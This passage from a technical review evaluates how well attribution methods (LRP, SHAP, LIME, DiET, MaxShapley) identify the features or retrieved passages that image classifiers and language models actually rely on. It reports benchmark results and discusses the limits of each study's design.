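These results weaken a common kind of evidence for attribution methods. In a well-known case from 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers took this as evidence that LRP could reveal what a network had learned. The network may well have relied on the watermark, but LRP would probably have highlighted it even if the network had not. A test that counts a highlighted watermark as a success therefore needs a comparison network for which the watermark is uninformative. Benchmarks that insert artificial lesions into brain scans have the same problem if the lesions stand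 out from the surrounding tissue.

Like *ChaosMining*, the study did not test LIME. It also did not test KernelSHAP. LIME usually hides whole patches of an image and records how the output changes. It doesn't multiply by a pixel's brightness, so it could behave differently. The study also used only one basic type of network and did not measure how the cats and dogs themselves scored.

### Training a model to ignore erased pixels

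Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) had earlier proposed changing the model instead of the explainer. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, they argue that attributions go wrong because models react when irrelevant pixels, such as the sky behind the camel, are erased. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), trains a copy of the model until erasing those pixels no longer affects its predictions.

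They define "distractor" statistically. The *signal* is the smallest set of pixels that contains all the information about the label, and the distractor is the rest, which must contain none. Sand behind a camel belongs to the signal if camels usually stand on sand. A suppressor also belongs to the signal, because the prediction gets worse without it.

Nobody knows in advance which pixels are distractors, so DiET has to find them while it trains the copy:

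1. It starts with an exact copy of the model and a mask for each picture that keeps every pixel.
2. It shrinks the masks as far as it can while the copy's output stays nearly the same, filling the erased pixels with a uniform colour close to the average of the dataset.
3. It rounds each mask, so that every pixel is either kept or erased.
4. It retrains the copy to give the same output for the masked and the full picture, and to match the original model.
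5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with smaller and smaller masks.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on two datasets with known signals. One had handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with smaller digits and patches of noise as distractors. The other had chest X-rays in which a barely visible patch of noise marked every healthy patient. The model relied entirely on that patch. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers moved the patch to the patients with pneumonia.

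For a true signal of $n$ pixels, the overlap was the number of pixels in both the signal and the $n$ highest-scoring pixels, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Method | Digits | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad (based on gradients) | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

An overlap of 0.821 means that about 90% of the chosen pixels were correct, and 0.016 means about 3%. Bhalla and colleagues write that SHAP did about as well as random scores, even when it scored larger regions instead of single pixels. In the X-rays, SHAP missed the patch, the only thing the model used. The patch was hard to see, unlike the watermark on the cats and dogs, so a benchmark's result can depend on how visible its signal is.

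DiET's masks explain the retrained copy rather than the original model. The two models made the same prediction for at least 99.5% of pictures in all three of the paper's datasets, but models can agree that often and still use different features, as the two income networks did in Frye and colleagues' test. If the original model reacts to the sky, DiET trains that reaction out of the copy, and an engineer looking for the fault would not find it in the mask. The method also needs the training data and full access to the model, so a bank couldn't apply it to a model it rents from another company.

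### Features inside a language model

Researchers also apply SHAP to features inside language models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as praise.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores for such features with the features' measured effects in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Using an autoencoder with 32,768 features, they trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They scored the features with SHAP, then strengthened 116 of them inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the model's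 preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

| Rank correlation between SHAP scores and effects | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Direction | −0.05 | −0.16 |

Neither correlation for direction differs significantly from zero. For the neural network, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Several methods can therefore agree on a ranking that matches the measured effects poorly.

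Part of the mismatch comes from the study's design. SHAP explained the classifiers, but the interventions changed GPT-2, which may not use the same features to choose its next word. It also matters that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP scores without removing their signs. For the linear classifier, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in the 2,000 scored reviews and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so chance mostly determines that difference and the sign of the score. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

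Scores for single sentences avoid the averaging, but they didn't match the effects well either. To test these scores, the researchers switched features off instead of strengthening them. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation was 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction with the linear classifier, and 0.08 and 0.09 with the neural network.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made known changes to sentences, either adding a clause that expressed a feeling or deleting the one word that did. They checked whether the changed features scored higher than randomly chosen ones. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, barely better than chance. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so there is no single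 one to find.

### Irrelevant passages in a prompt

Many AI search tools retrieve passages from the web and have a language model write an answer from them. Some of the passages are usually irrelevant, and an attribution method should rank those last. *TracLLM* (2025) describes how to apply existing methods to this task by treating each passage as a feature. ContextCite, for example, extends LIME to passages.

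*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) used three sets of about 100 questions, with six passages per question. Two people marked which passages were relevant. Six passages form only 64 coalitions (subsets), so Shapley values can be computed exactly. A language model answers the question from each coalition, and a language model acting as judge grades each answer from 0 to 1. That grade is used as the coalition's value.

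Patel and colleagues measured errors with the same overlap score as the DiET test, comparing the relevant passages with an equal number of top-ranked passages. With two relevant passages out of six, a random ranking would score 0.24 on average.

MaxShapley, the method the paper proposes, scored 0.88 on one of the three sets. That score means an irrelevant passage reached the top two for about 18% of the questions, if every question had two relevant passages and the ranking never missed both. KernelSHAP came close to this score but used at least 15 times as much text. On another set, leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, scored only 0.52. When two passages contain the same fact, removing either one hardly changes the answer, so both can score near zero. On a larger collection of 2,417 questions, some requiring up to five facts to be combined, MaxShapley averaged lower but still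 above 0.70.

Patel and colleagues also show how an irrelevant passage can receive a positive score. Asked about the writer Connie May Fowler and given four relevant passages, the model answered that she was "definitely a memoirist", and the judge graded this answer 0.3. With one irrelevant passage added, the model gave almost the same answer without "definitely", and the judge graded it 1.0. Both grades stayed the same in ten runs, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. With six passages, this comparison has a weight of 1/30 in the Shapley formula, so it adds about 0.02 to the irrelevant passage's score.

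Small scores like this one make the bottom of the ranking unstable. Patel and colleagues therefore set every score below 0.05 to zero for all methods except their own. This changed the agreement with the human labels by at most 0.05. The order of the passages in the prompt had a larger effect. In a test on 30 questions, putting the relevant passages first raised MaxShapley's score by 0.12 compared with a random order.

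MaxShapley splits an answer into key points and has a language model rate how well each passage supports each point, rather than grading the whole answer. It scores a set of passages by the best support the set contains for each point, so exact Shapley values can be computed with simple arithmetic. But the method never tests what the answering model would have written without a passage. If that model could already produce the answer from its training, a passage that supports the answer still gets full credit. The human labels have the same limit because they mark whether a passage is relevant, not whether the model used it.

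*Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) tested a LIME-like method on questions with ten passages, some correct and the rest noise. The method ranked the correct passages more than 20% better than the other attribution methods tested.

Results for LIME also depend on how researchers measure the change in the output. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a list of facts about a person and had it write a biography. They checked whether each method's top-ranked fact was among the best matches for a sentence of the biography, based on shared wording.

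| Method | Top-ranked fact among the best matches |
|---|---|
| LIME, using newly generated text | 94% |
| Gradient SHAP | 35% |
| LIME, using the probability of the original sentence | 17% |

The two versions of LIME differ mainly in the output they measure. The first generates new text from each altered prompt and scores how much worse it gets, while the second records how much less likely the original sentence becomes. The reference, which Rezaee and colleagues call a simple heuristic, may favor the first version because comparing generated texts is closer to matching words than comparing probabilities is. The 17% therefore doesn't show that the second version misjudged which facts the model used.
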